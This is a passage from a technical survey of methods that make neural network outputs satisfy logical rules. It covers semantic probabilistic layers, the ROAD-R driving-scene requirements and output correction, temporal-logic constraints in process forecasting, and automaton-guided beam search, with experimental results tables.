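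Conditioned training can correct this with a score of −5 for reptile and 5.85 for crocodile. Both labels together then have a probability of 0.70, neither has 0.30, and reptile alone has 0.002. But the scores are no longer meaningful on their own. Without the formula, they give crocodile a probability of 0.997 and reptile 0.007, so the network would predict a crocodile that isn't a reptile. Separate training gives worse probabilities under the original formula, but its scores can be used with a different one.

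"Independent representations" is still too strong, because the labels share most of the network's layers and all of its training images, even though the ordinary loss is a sum of one term per label. If every crocodile in those images was labelled a reptile, the network may recognise both from the same features. The same problem arises with hospital process rules, since a tagger trained on compliant cases had no examples of what a relaxed rule would allow. The group did not test the claim by changing a formula after training. The claim is most plausible for a stricter formula, or for a choice among combinations that the training data contained.

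### Semantic probabilistic layers

A network can also learn how the labels depend on one another and condition on the formula at the same time. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with

P(y|x) = q(y|x) · c(x,y) / Z(x)

Here c is 1 if the output satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of q · c over all outputs. The distribution q can model dependence between labels, for example as a weighted mixture of classifiers that each treat the labels as independent. In the crocodile example, one classifier with weight 0.7 could predict both labels and another with weight 0.3 could predict neither, which gives the correct probabilities even before conditioning.

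The layer represents q and c as circuits. If both circuits divide the labels into groups in the same way, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. Finding the most probable valid output exactly in that time also requires that no output satisfy two branches of a sum, a condition that a mixture violates. The layer therefore approximates this output by replacing sums with maxima. The result is always valid but may not be the most probable valid output, so the guarantee about fully correct predictions no longer strictly holds.

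The group compared the layer with a semantic loss on three tasks. In the first, the network finds the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with missing links. In the second, it predicts how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from how they rank six others. In the third, it finds the cheapest route across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, with the percentage of valid outputs in brackets.

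| Task | Network alone | Semantic loss | Probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6 (7.0) | 28.5 (75.2) | 37.6 (100) |
| Sushi rankings | 1.0 (2.7) | 15.0 (69.8) | 20.8 (100) |
| Warcraft routes | 55.0 (56.9) | 59.4 (61.2) | 78.2 (100) |

On Warcraft, the share of correct labels fell from 97.7 to 96.3 percent, even though many more whole routes were correct. A valid route that takes a wrong turn can differ from the correct one in many places, whereas a broken route may differ in only one.

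The Warcraft formula was also difficult to compile. Ahmed and colleagues give the circuit's size as 10¹⁰. According to Ledaguenel and colleagues, Ahmed's group made the computation tractable by allowing only routes of up to 29 steps, the longest in the training set. A longer correct route in the test set would then have a probability of zero, so this limit could turn an exact rule into a noisy one.

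The group also compared the layer with an earlier trained layer that guarantees valid outputs too, using 12 datasets with class hierarchies, most of them from genomics. The probabilistic layer got significantly more outputs entirely right on 11 datasets and did about as well on the other.

None of Ahmed's comparisons tests conditioning only at inference. Part of the layer's lead over the semantic loss must come from excluding invalid outputs, and the rest from training. A later experiment on the same kind of map helps separate these two effects.

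### Casper and the value of training through a layer

Konathala and colleagues tested their Casper layer during training, at inference, and at both stages. The table shows the percentage of routes with the lowest possible cost.

| Where the layer was used | 12 × 12 maps | 30 × 30 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.7 | 5.1 |
| Training only | 57.8 | 5.7 |
| Inference only | 78.3 | 11.5 |
| Both | 78.7 | 12.1 |

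Nearly all the improvement came from inference. Training added a further 0.4 and 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. Inference alone also scored close to the 78.2 percent of Ahmed's trained layer, although the two groups encoded the routes and measured success differently. On the larger maps, all of Casper's routes were valid, but fewer than one in eight was optimal.

Casper avoids the sum over valid outputs by fixing one variable at a time. It first compiles the rules from the last variable back to the first, so that it never reaches a variable with no allowed value. In the two-step example, suppose A must be followed by C and the last label must be D. These rules leave no label for step 2 if step 1 is A, so compilation adds a rule that step 1 must be B. Konathala and colleagues prove that the layer makes the same choices at inference as a greedy procedure that picks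 the most probable label the compiled rules allow at each step. The layer's adjustment of the probabilities therefore matters only for training and for anyone who uses the probabilities themselves.

Compilation can still be very slow. For r rules and n variables with up to k values each, its time grows as (r + n) × k^(w+1), where w is a measure of how interlinked the variables are, closely related to treewidth. Casper compiles once, before training, and gives up finding the best valid output so that later steps are fast. In a task where the network reads handwritten digits and their sum must be consistent, Casper could handle 1,024 digits, taking 240 seconds per pass over the data. The semantic probabilistic layer took 4.1 seconds with two digits and exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example with 16 digits. It also exceeded the limit on the 12 × 12 maps when routes were encoded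 step by step.

For Sudoku, the group applied Casper separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. It completed 66.0 percent of boards correctly, compared with 25.2 percent for the best approximate method. A conventional solver then corrected many of the remaining errors, raising the figures to 84.7 and 81.0 percent respectively.

Training through the layer has a weakness similar to one in the perceptron CRF. When Casper raises a legal value from 0.3 to 0.405 and lowers an illegal one from 0.5 to 0.395, the results depend only on the sum of the two original values, so the task loss gives the network no signal to prefer the legal value without the layer's correction. Konathala and colleagues add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the correction. Without this term, training through the layer scored 77.5 and 11.0 percent on the two map sizes, slightly below using the layer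 only at inference.

### When the model learns the dependencies itself

All these methods need a distribution simple enough to combine with the formula. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* uses a more complex one. One network estimates each label's probability separately, and a second predicts the labels in order, using these estimates and the labels already chosen. Since every label can depend on all the earlier ones, summing over valid outputs and finding the best output are both intractable. The system therefore uses beam search, keeping the four most probable partial outputs at each step. A logic solver removes every partial output that has no valid completion, which guarantees that the final output satisfies the formula.

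The researchers compared this system on 11 datasets with the trained correction layer from *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*. That layer handles only rules of a restricted form, such as "if a scan shows the abdomen, but not its middle or upper part, it shows the lower part", which lets it correct an output in time proportional to the number of rules. On eight of the nine datasets where the results differed noticeably, the sequential model was more accurate than both the separate classifiers and the correction layer, even without using the rules. On a dataset of web pages about the arts, it got 36.5 percent of outputs entirely right, compared with 20.9 percent for the separate classifiers and 22.2 percent for the correction layer. Adding the solver barely changed accuracy on any dataset, because the model had learned to follow the rules almost always.

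Adding the rules to the model's training on unlabelled data had mixed results. The exact semantic loss is intractable for this model, so the researchers used beam search to find five probable outputs and reduced the probability of the invalid ones. On a medical dataset, this raised accuracy by 5.4 percent when half the training data was unlabelled but lowered it by 12.4 percent when 95 percent was. On a genetics dataset with 90 percent unlabelled, accuracy fell by 70.5 percent. This may be partly because the penalty has no minimum. The semantic loss reaches zero when all the probability is on valid outputs, but this penalty keeps falling as an invalid output becomes less probable, which can overwhelm the training signal from the few labelled examples.

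In the synthetic tasks of Buleshnyi and colleagues, these comparisons depend on the formula. For yes/no labels, as the formula tightened from two to four clauses per label, the plain network's violations fell from 10.46 to 4.04 percent of outputs, and the gain from repair fell from 3.86 to 1.60 percent. Over the same range, a trained correction layer went from a gain of 1.02 percent to a loss of 1.58 percent. Repair cannot cause such a loss for a given network, because it changes only outputs that violate the formula, and every correct output in these tasks satisfies it.

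For real-valued outputs, however, replacing them with the nearest valid values reduced the average error by 2.6 percent with the loosest formulas and by 5.0 percent with the tightest. A trained correction layer increased the error by 38 percent with two clauses per variable, and compiling it timed out with more than two.

Training with the formula did help in an experiment where the labels were hidden and the training data recorded only whether the correct labels satisfied a formula. DeepProbLog, a system that combines a network with probabilistic logic, learned the hidden labels by computing the formula's probability from them. It predicted whether the formula was satisfied better than a network that guessed this directly, but only for moderately tight formulas and mainly when the networks were small. With deeper networks, the two performed comparably. Conditioning at inference could not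 replace training with the formula here, because without labels there would be no trained classifier to condition.

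## Labelling road scenes under written requirements

Driving software must detect nearby road users and identify their actions and locations. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds logical requirements to a dataset of 22 driving videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights in each frame, and each box has a set of labels from a list of 41. Ten of the labels are for agents such as cars and pedestrians, 12 are for locations, and 19 are for actions, which include the colours of traffic lights.

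A detector finds the boxes and, for each one, gives every label a score between 0 and 1. It outputs the labels whose scores exceed a threshold θ. Labelling a box is therefore a problem like those of Ledaguenel's group, with 41 yes/no labels and a formula. The requirements specify which labels may occur together in one frame, and none concerns the order of events.

### The 243 requirements

Each requirement is a list of labels or negated labels, at least one of which must hold. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", two of them are:

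- A traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time: ¬Red ∨ ¬Green
- Anything that is crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist: ¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist

Of the 243 requirements, 214 forbid a pair of labels, as the first one does. Another 27 connect agents with the actions they can perform. The last two require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together the requirements allow 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible label sets, or about one in 441,000.

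The group wrote a list of requirements by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that every annotated box satisfied. It left out rules of conduct, such as that pedestrians should cross at crossings, because people break them. It also dropped the true rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some boxes had both labels by mistake and the group wanted the requirements to be consistent with the existing dataset.

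By contrast, Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, adapted the list to 251 requirements before annotation began on a larger set of American driving videos. They included the rule about moving both ways and sent every violation back to the annotators. After four rounds, no violations were left. The checks led to corrections in 6,276 of the dataset's roughly 54,000 tracks, where a track is the set of boxes that follow one agent through a video.

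### What the unconstrained detectors got wrong

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video detectors without the requirements. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 percent of the outputs broke at least one requirement. The share was lowest at 0.1 and reached 99 percent at 0.9.

A stricter threshold produced more violations. At a threshold of 0, a detector would output all 41 labels and break all 214 rules about pairs. At a threshold of 1, it would output no labels and break only the two requirements that a box have an agent and a location. Most outputs in the experiment broke about two requirements, which suggests that most violations came from boxes with too few labels rather than from impossible combinations. Still, every detector labelled at least one traffic light both red and green.

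More accurate detectors did not reliably break fewer requirements. For example, RCGRU was more accurate than C2D, the simplest of the six detectors, but broke more requirements.

### Adding the requirements to the loss

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a box scores of 0.9 for traffic light, 0.6 for red and 0.8 for green. It will label the box as a traffic light that is both red and green.

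The constrained loss adds a penalty, α Σ (1 − t(r)), to the ordinary loss, where t(r) is the degree to which the scores satisfy requirement r and α sets the penalty's weight. The group tried three kinds of soft logic for computing t. In the example, "not red" has a value of 0.4 and "not green" has a value of 0.2.

| Soft logic | Value of "P or Q" | Red-green requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
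| Gödel | The larger value | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | The sum, capped at 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | The sum minus the product | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Nandwani's group used one of the three versions, Łukasiewicz logic, for role labelling. None of the three significantly reduced the number of outputs that broke a requirement. One possible reason is that a detector examines tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, nearly all of them background. The ordinary loss trains it to give those boxes no labels, while the penalty pushes it to give each one an agent and a location.

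### Choosing which labels to flip

The constrained output leaves the network alone and repairs its decisions. A solver receives the 243 requirements as hard constraints and the detector's 41 yes/no decisions as soft ones, each with a cost for reversing it. It returns the legal output with the lowest total cost. The solver needed only about a millisecond. The group tried three costs:

- Minimal distance: every reversal costs 1, so the solver changes as few labels as possible.
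- Average precision: reversing a label costs more if the detector is generally reliable on that label.
- Average precision times output: the cost also depends on the detector's confidence in this decision, which is the score for a label above the threshold and 1 minus the score for a label below it.

Suppose the detector's average precision is 0.5 for red and 0.4 for green. With minimal distance, removing either colour has a penalty of 1, so the two repairs tie. With average precision, removing green has the smaller penalty, so the light becomes red. With average precision times output, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for removing red and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for removing green, so the light becomes green.

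When corrections are chosen by minimal distance, a box with no labels is labelled "traffic light", even if it shows only empty road. Adding that label takes one change, because the requirements allow a traffic light to have no location and no colour. Adding "car" would take three changes, because a car also needs an action and a location.

Confidence has little influence even in the third method. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty for reversing a label with a score of 0.99 is less than twice the penalty for reversing an equally reliable label with a score of 0.51. To find the most probable legal output, as conditioning does, the method would have to use the logarithm of the odds as the penalty, which is 4.6 for the first label and 0.04 for the second. The group did not test this.

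### Accuracy and violations

The group measured accuracy by frame mean average precision (f-mAP), which ranks the predicted boxes for each label by score and measures how many of the highest-ranked ones are correct. Here, a box counts as correct only if its overlap with a true box is at least half of their combined area. The table gives the average over all six detectors and the score of the best one, RCGRU.

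| Method | Six detectors | RCGRU | Outputs that break a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 29.57 | 30.78 | More than 90% |
| Penalty only (Łukasiewicz) | 30.25 | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Correction only, minimal distance | 29.30 | 30.56 | None |
| Correction only, precision × output | 29.64 | 30.78 | None |
| Penalty and precision × output | 30.35 | 31.81 | None |

Training accounted for nearly all the accuracy, while compliance with the requirements came entirely from inference. Minimal distance lowered the accuracy of every detector. The penalty raised accuracy less consistently than its average suggests. It lowered SlowFast's score from 28.79 to 28.47, and at a stricter threshold for box overlap, all three versions of the penalty made RCLSTM less accurate.

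The gain of 0.07 points from correction alone is too small to mean much, since the group reports the best of nine thresholds for each detector. F-mAP is also a poor measure of what correction does. After reversing a decision, the group sets the label's score to 0.001 beyond the threshold. In the example, red drops from 0.6 to 0.499, which moves the box only slightly down the ranking, although the output has changed from an impossible light to a green one. According to *Getting Started*, the instructions for a challenge on the dataset, the organisers instead used F1 for compliant predictions, which counts the labels that a system outputs.

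Setting scores this way also ties the guarantee to one threshold. For RCLSTM with the penalty, correction worked best at a threshold of 0.9. If red and green both scored above 0.9, correction would lower the rejected label's score to 0.899. At a threshold of 0.5, the same scores would again label the light both red and green.

### Training with fewer labelled videos

In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) trained RCGRU on different shares of the labelled data and found that the penalty helped more when the detector had fewer labels.

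| Labelled data used | No requirements | Gödel penalty | Łukasiewicz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 |

With 10 percent of the labels, the largest gain was 1.85 points. It rose to 2.75 when the researchers also applied the penalty to an equal amount of unlabelled video after an initial phase of ordinary training.

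The researchers first had to make the penalty fit in memory, so they went through the labels one at a time and updated only the requirements that mention each label. The obvious method instead builds an array with an entry for every combination of candidate box, requirement and label, and nearly all the entries are zero because most requirements mention only two labels. With 55,000 boxes in each of 10 frames, 200 requirements and 50 labels, one such array takes about 20 gibibytes, and the computation needs five such arrays. On a 24-gibibyte graphics card, the obvious method could handle at most 40 requirements, while the researchers' method handled all 243.

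Khan and colleagues found that the penalty still made training on ROAD-Waymo about 2.75 times slower. With the Gödel version, f-mAP on the test videos rose from 15.72 to 16.89 for locations but fell from 16.00 to 15.66 for actions.

### PiShield

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that adds a correcting layer, called a Shield Layer, to any network built with the PyTorch library. A developer supplies the number of outputs and a file of requirements, one per line. Each requirement is either a logical clause or a linear inequality, such as a patient's maximum temperature being at least the minimum.

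A developer can apply the layer only at inference, by building it outside the network and passing the finished outputs through it, or use it in training as the network's last step, so that the loss applies to the corrected outputs. The final output complies with the requirements either way. Editing the file changes the requirements, but a network trained through the layer has adapted to the old ones.

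Training with the layer raised f-mAP on ROAD-R from 28.8 to 30.3, according to *CCN+* by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, whose framework makes a network comply with its requirements by design. The older correction layer, which handles only rules of a restricted form, could not enforce the 214 rules about pairs because they contain no positive label. *PiShield* gives no score for the layer used only at inference, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training through the layer and how much from correcting the output. Konathala and colleagues measured the two separately on route-finding maps and found that nearly all the benefit came from correcting the output at inference.

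*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) also keeps the two parts separate on this dataset, with a transformer detector and a symbolic component that encodes the requirements.

### What a guarantee of compliance covers

Suppose the box in the example shows a red traffic light for the car's own lane, with low sun on the lens. Correction by average precision times output removes "red" and leaves "green". The corrected output satisfies all 243 requirements, but a car that acted on it would drive through a red light. Driving software could have treated the contradiction in the original output as a warning and slowed down. After correction, it no longer has that warning unless the system records which boxes it changed.

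A little later the light shows red and amber together, as British traffic lights do before they turn green. One of the requirements is that a red light cannot be amber, so a detector that reads the light correctly breaks the rule, and correction makes its output wrong. The requirement passed the group's check because no annotated box has both labels. Another requirement is that a cyclist cannot brake. It has no exceptions in the annotations either, but cyclists on real roads do slow down, and the label "brake" covers an agent that is slowing down.

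The list is also incomplete. It lets a car be labelled as moving both towards the camera and away from it, because the group dropped the rule against this. Stoian and colleagues show an unconstrained detector making this mistake, and enforcing the 243 requirements would not prevent it. Each requirement applies to a single box, so two overlapping boxes can label the same traffic light red and green. If the detector misses a pedestrian, no requirement is broken, because there is no box to check.

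Translating a rule into logic can also leave gaps. *PiShield* includes a sample file for images that may contain a traffic light. One line requires a light to have a colour and three forbid pairs of colours, but all four apply only if the output includes "traffic light". An output of red and green without "traffic light" therefore satisfies the whole file.

The package guarantees compliance for every input, even a completely black frame, so a compliant output is no evidence that the detector recognised anything. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses a test that reveals more about the networks themselves. On 3,143 ROAD-R images with four labels (red light, car in front, stop and move forward), it checks whether small changes to an image could make networks break constraints they had satisfied. With a correcting layer, no such change could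 break the constraints, however badly the networks performed.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) places networks with built-in requirements at one end of a scale of assurances and networks trained without requirements at the other. It defines these assurances relative to given requirements, so even the strongest assurance depends on what those requirements cover. In ROAD-R, no requirement connects one frame to the next, so a detector could label the same traffic light red and green in alternate frames and still satisfy every requirement.

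## Generating a sequence under temporal rules, including rules unknown in training

A tagger receives its whole input before it outputs any labels, and that input fixes the number of labels and contains evidence about each one. A generator produces the rest of a business case, a melody or a sentence one symbol at a time, with no such input for the steps ahead. The probabilities for each symbol depend on all the symbols before it. The generator also determines the length of the sequence, by producing a special end symbol.

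Suppose a generator starts a case with a request (probability 0.6) or a note (0.4). After a request, it ends the case with probability 0.9, or adds a reply with probability 0.1 and then ends. After a note, it always ends. Its possible outputs are a request alone (0.54), a note alone (0.40) and a request with a reply (0.06). Suppose a rule then requires a reply at some point after every request. If the generator takes the most probable legal symbol at each step, it starts with a request and must then add a reply, even though a note alone also satisfies the rule and was nearly seven times as probable. If the case had room for only one activity, starting with a request would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

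The two-step tagger made the same mistake with the same probabilities, but Viterbi decoding could correct it. A generator's scores for step 20 depend on all 19 earlier choices, and 16 activities give about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible 20-step sequences, far too many for a Viterbi table.

### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for rules about order. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

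- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds at this step or a later one.
- G p: p holds at this step and every later one.
- p U q: q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step before that.

The rule about requests is G(request → F reply), which means that a reply must come at some point after every request. This is the Response template of Declare.

Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton for this formula needs two states, "nothing due" and "reply due". To use it with a generator, *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) adds an end symbol, which leads from "nothing due" to a success state and from "reply due" to a failure state. No symbol leads out of the success or failure state. A sequence that reaches the length limit without an end symbol also counts as a violation.

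In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Declare rules produce much smaller automata. The group combined 7 to 56 rules per dataset, and the resulting automata had 6 to 13 states.

Like a must-constraint with no time limit, the rule about requests can be permanently broken only when the sequence ends, so a generator can run for many steps without any sign of a problem.

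### Adding a logical loss in training

Mezini's group forecasts how a running case will continue, given roughly its first half. The researchers train the network on

L = α L_D + (1 − α) L_φ

Here L_D is the ordinary cross-entropy for the next activity, L_φ is a constraint penalty, and α sets the balance between them. Two versions of the penalty were tried.

The local version works step by step on the recorded training traces. At step t, vₜ is the total probability of the symbols after which no continuation could satisfy the rules. The loss is the average of −ln(1 − vₜ). In the group's worked example, the trace is note, request, note, reply, end, and the network gives the end symbol a probability of 0.15 at the step after the request and 0.20 at the step after the second note. Ending at either point would leave a reply due, and nothing else could break the rule permanently. The loss is therefore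 (−ln 0.85 − ln 0.80) / 5 = 0.077.

Masking divides by the same quantity, 1 − vₜ, at that step. If training brings it close to 1, masking changes little, so the two methods should combine well, although the group did not try this.

The global version approximates the semantic loss by sampling whole sequences from the network, estimating the probability that they satisfy the rules, and taking −ln of that estimate. If three sampled sequences have probabilities of 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02 of satisfying the rules, the mean is 0.33 and the loss is 1.11.

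Training needs gradients, which cannot pass through a random choice between symbols. The group therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax to replace each choice with a vector that puts nearly all its weight on one symbol. For the same reason, it writes the automaton as matrices that track the probability of each state. The global loss applies to any LTLf rule and trains the network on its own output. But the network has to generate complete sequences throughout training, and the sampling makes the gradients noisier.

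The researchers tested both losses on three public event logs, covering sepsis patients in a hospital, closed problem reports and travel permits. The training sets had 547 to 1,665 traces. They extracted Declare rules that at least 85 percent of the test traces satisfied, then removed every training and test trace that broke any of those rules. Finally, they replaced 10 to 40 percent of the activities in the training traces with random ones. At 40 percent noise, fewer than 5 percent of the training traces for sepsis and travel permits still satisfied all the rules.

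The table shows results for a transformer that always output the most probable next activity, with α = 0.25 for the local loss and 0.75 for the global one. Similarity is high when few insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps would turn the forecast into the true continuation. All figures are percentages.

| Log, noise | Compliance, no penalty | Local | Global | Similarity, no penalty | Local | Global |
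|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 10% | 90.1 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| Sepsis, 40% | 63.2 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Problem reports, 10% | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Problem reports, 40% | 91.6 | 98.6 | 100 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.4 |
| Travel permits, 10% | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Travel permits, 40% | 85.4 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

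Both penalties greatly increased compliance when the data was noisy, but usually changed similarity little. The largest gain in similarity came from an LSTM on the sepsis log at 30 percent noise. With the global loss, its similarity rose from 68.1 to 74.5 percent and its compliance from 75.1 to 99.6 percent. The network had learned false patterns from the random activities, and the rules contradicted some of them.

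Putting too much weight on the global loss harms the forecasts. With α = 0.05 and 10 percent noise, all of the LSTM's sepsis forecasts complied with the rules, but similarity fell from 73.9 to 52.2 percent. The global loss rewards any legal sequence, even a wrong one. On the problem reports, similarity stayed near 81 percent at almost every heavy weighting, which suggests that the network had settled on a few continuations that were safe for any case. The local loss was much less sensitive to α, probably because it is computed on real traces.

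The experimental design favours the penalty in two ways. The rules came from the test traces, so they carried information about the cases the network had to forecast, and no correct answer broke them. The researchers also compared the penalty only with networks that had no rules. A mask on the unpenalised network could have prevented nearly all the violations without retraining. These results don't show whether the mask would also have raised similarity, but in role labelling, constrained inference alone beat a penalty alone.

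Mezini and colleagues argue that process rules should be applied during training because these rules often hold for the entire process and may be known before anyone collects data, whereas users of language models usually have rules for one task at a time. They also report that the LSTM needed far fewer passes over the data with a penalty. On the sepsis log with 10 percent noise, it took 568 passes with the global loss and 1,327 without it. But each pass with the global loss takes more computation, and they do not report training times.

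High compliance on three logs does not guarantee high compliance on other tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* applies the global loss to two transformers that plan routes across a small grid containing bombs. One hit a bomb in every run until the penalty made up 60 percent of the total loss. At 60 percent it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and it did both only at 80 percent. The other avoided bombs in 49.9 percent of runs at its best setting, up from 35.3 percent. When the rule also required reaching a goal, it complied in 4.7 percent of runs, up from 1.8 percent.

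### Searching with the automaton instead

Masking is the simplest way to enforce such rules on a trained generator, and engineers use it most in language models. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains that masking leaves the model unmodified and removes only the tokens that cannot lead to a complete legal output. Masking distorts a generator's distribution as it did the two-step tagger's. It does not account for how rarely the model follows a request with a reply, so in the opening example it outputs that pair 60 percent of the time, whereas conditioning on the rule gives 13 percent. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that the distortion also occurs in speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a faster method propose tokens for the model to check. In *GrammarRL*, the researchers train the model with the mask in place, using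 rewards for complete outputs, so that its weights can adapt.

A wider search can reduce the damage without any training. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, combine an automaton with beam search, which extends several partial sequences, or beams, side by side. The method works as follows:

1. Translate the rules into an automaton, and compute for each state the smallest number of symbols that would lead to acceptance. If acceptance is out of reach, this distance is infinite.
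2. At each step, let the network score every possible next symbol for each of the k beams.
3. Remove every symbol that leads to a state whose distance is greater than the number of steps left.
4. Raise the scores of symbols that bring the automaton closer to acceptance.
5. Keep the k sequences with the highest scores, and return to step 2 until the length limit.
6. Rank the finished sequences by the network's own probabilities and return the best.

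In the group's example, a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end symbol one. The distance, meaning the number of tokens still needed, is 5 at the start, 4 once "cat" has appeared, 2 once "politician" has appeared and 1 once both have. If only "cat" has been written and three tokens are left, the text can no longer satisfy the rule.

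The increase in step 4 depends on how close the deadline is. If d is the current distance and r the number of steps left, its strength is

s = s_min + (1 − s_min) · min(1, (d/r)^γ)

With s_min = 0.5, γ = 1, a distance of 5, and 20 steps left, s is 0.625. A helpful symbol's log probability then moves 62.5 percent of the way towards the best symbol's, for example from −9 to −4 if the best symbol's is −1. With five steps left, s is 1 and the two log probabilities are almost equal. Without this step, the network might not produce the required words until the only way to fit them in was one after another.

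Collura and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the rules if acceptance is reachable in the steps available at the start and the search applies step 3 every time. Every surviving sequence can then be completed in the steps left. When no steps are left, its distance must be zero, so it has been accepted. The proof does not cover how probable the output is. In the opening example, a search with two beams would keep both the request and the note and find the better answer, while a search with one beam could drop the note at once.

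The proof also assumes that each surviving sequence has a permitted next symbol. This is true when every symbol moves the automaton, as in a process trace, but it can fail for words of several tokens, because the published algorithm moves the automaton only when a word is complete. If exactly four tokens are left and "politician" is still missing, its first token leaves the distance at 4 with three tokens to go, so step 3 removes that token. The higher scores in step 4 make such a dead end unlikely, and every output in the group's experiments met its constraints.

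In one experiment with fixed-length tagging, the researchers arranged Fashion-MNIST test images of clothing into outfits that obey 13 rules. For example, trousers cannot come after sandals, and every outfit needs some kind of shoe. The classifier had trained only on single images, so all the rules were new to it. By itself, it labelled 91.03 percent of the images and 64.09 percent of the whole outfits correctly. With ten beams, these figures rose to as much as 95.58 and 80.66 percent. Accuracy improved as the number of beams grew from two to ten, which suggests that the narrower searches missed better legal labellings. Because this classifier scores each image separately, Viterbi decoding with the automaton could have found the best legal labelling exactly.

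The other experiments used language models. In CommonGen, a model has to write a sentence containing a given set of words, so the rule changes with every item and no one could train a separate penalty for each. The group compared Collura's method with Ctrl-G, which guides the same language model with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate it. Both methods included all the required words every time, but Collura's was 4.7 times as fast with four beams and 1.3 times as fast with 128.

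The comparison of quality is less clear. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, the new method scored 47.9 and Ctrl-G scored 32.1. On two similar measures, CIDEr and SPICE, the new method scored slightly lower than Ctrl-G. The group took Ctrl-G's scores from an earlier paper, and since the new method leads only on BLEU-4, its lead of about 16 points may partly reflect a difference in how the two groups computed that measure.

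The researchers also required the words to appear in a given order. With their method, Llama 8B, a small open model, complied in every case. Without constraints, GPT-4 complied in 83.3 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 73.9 percent. A stronger model, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1, had again learned to follow the rule in nearly every case without help, complying in 99.8 percent. Llama with the researchers' method scored slightly higher than o1 on three of the four quality measures and 3.1 points lower on the fourth, ROUGE-L.

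### Changing the rules of a game

The outfit and word-list tasks show that a search can impose rules the network was not trained with. Neither task tests what happens when a new rule conflicts with patterns the network has learned, because the correct outputs in both already obeyed the new rules.

*Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator whose rules are separate from its neural networks. Like a hidden Markov model, it moves from one hidden state to the next, but its states consist of logical facts, such as where a player is standing. Logical rules, neural networks or both can determine the transitions. To track the possible states over time, the system keeps a set of sampled states and computes the exact probabilities of their next transitions under the rules.

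The researchers trained the system on image sequences from a simple version of the game NetHack, in which a character moves around a grid. Given a list of moves, the system had to generate the matching images. A separate classifier checked whether the character was in the right place. On a 10 × 10 grid, the system placed the character correctly 89.63 percent of the time, compared with 30.62 percent for a transformer and 1.54 percent for the same system with neural networks in place of the movement rules.

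After training, the group added a rule that the character must not enter the area to the right of its starting point. The paper shows one sequence generated under this rule. The character stays where it is when instructed to move right into the forbidden area, then carries out the remaining moves. The group did not test other methods on the new rule, and did not measure how often the system followed it or whether the images got worse.

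The new rule is likely to cause little loss of quality, because it changes only the character's position, and the network that draws the images had already learned to draw the character in each permitted square. A rule that led to a scene unlike any in the training data would be a harder test.

The paper's larger tests of generalisation change the situation but keep the rules the same. The researchers trained systems to predict whether enemies would kill the character, using one enemy, a 10 × 10 grid and ten moves, and then varied all three. Under the training conditions, the transformer had a balanced accuracy (the average over the two outcomes) of 75.72 percent, compared with 64.45 percent for the system with rules. The system with rules was more accurate in six of the seven new conditions. With two enemies, a 15 × 15 grid and 20 moves, it scored 77.13 percent and the transformer scored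 41.54 percent. Explicit rules helped the system cope with new conditions, but these tests did not measure whether it could cope with new rules.

### Molecules and melodies under new rules

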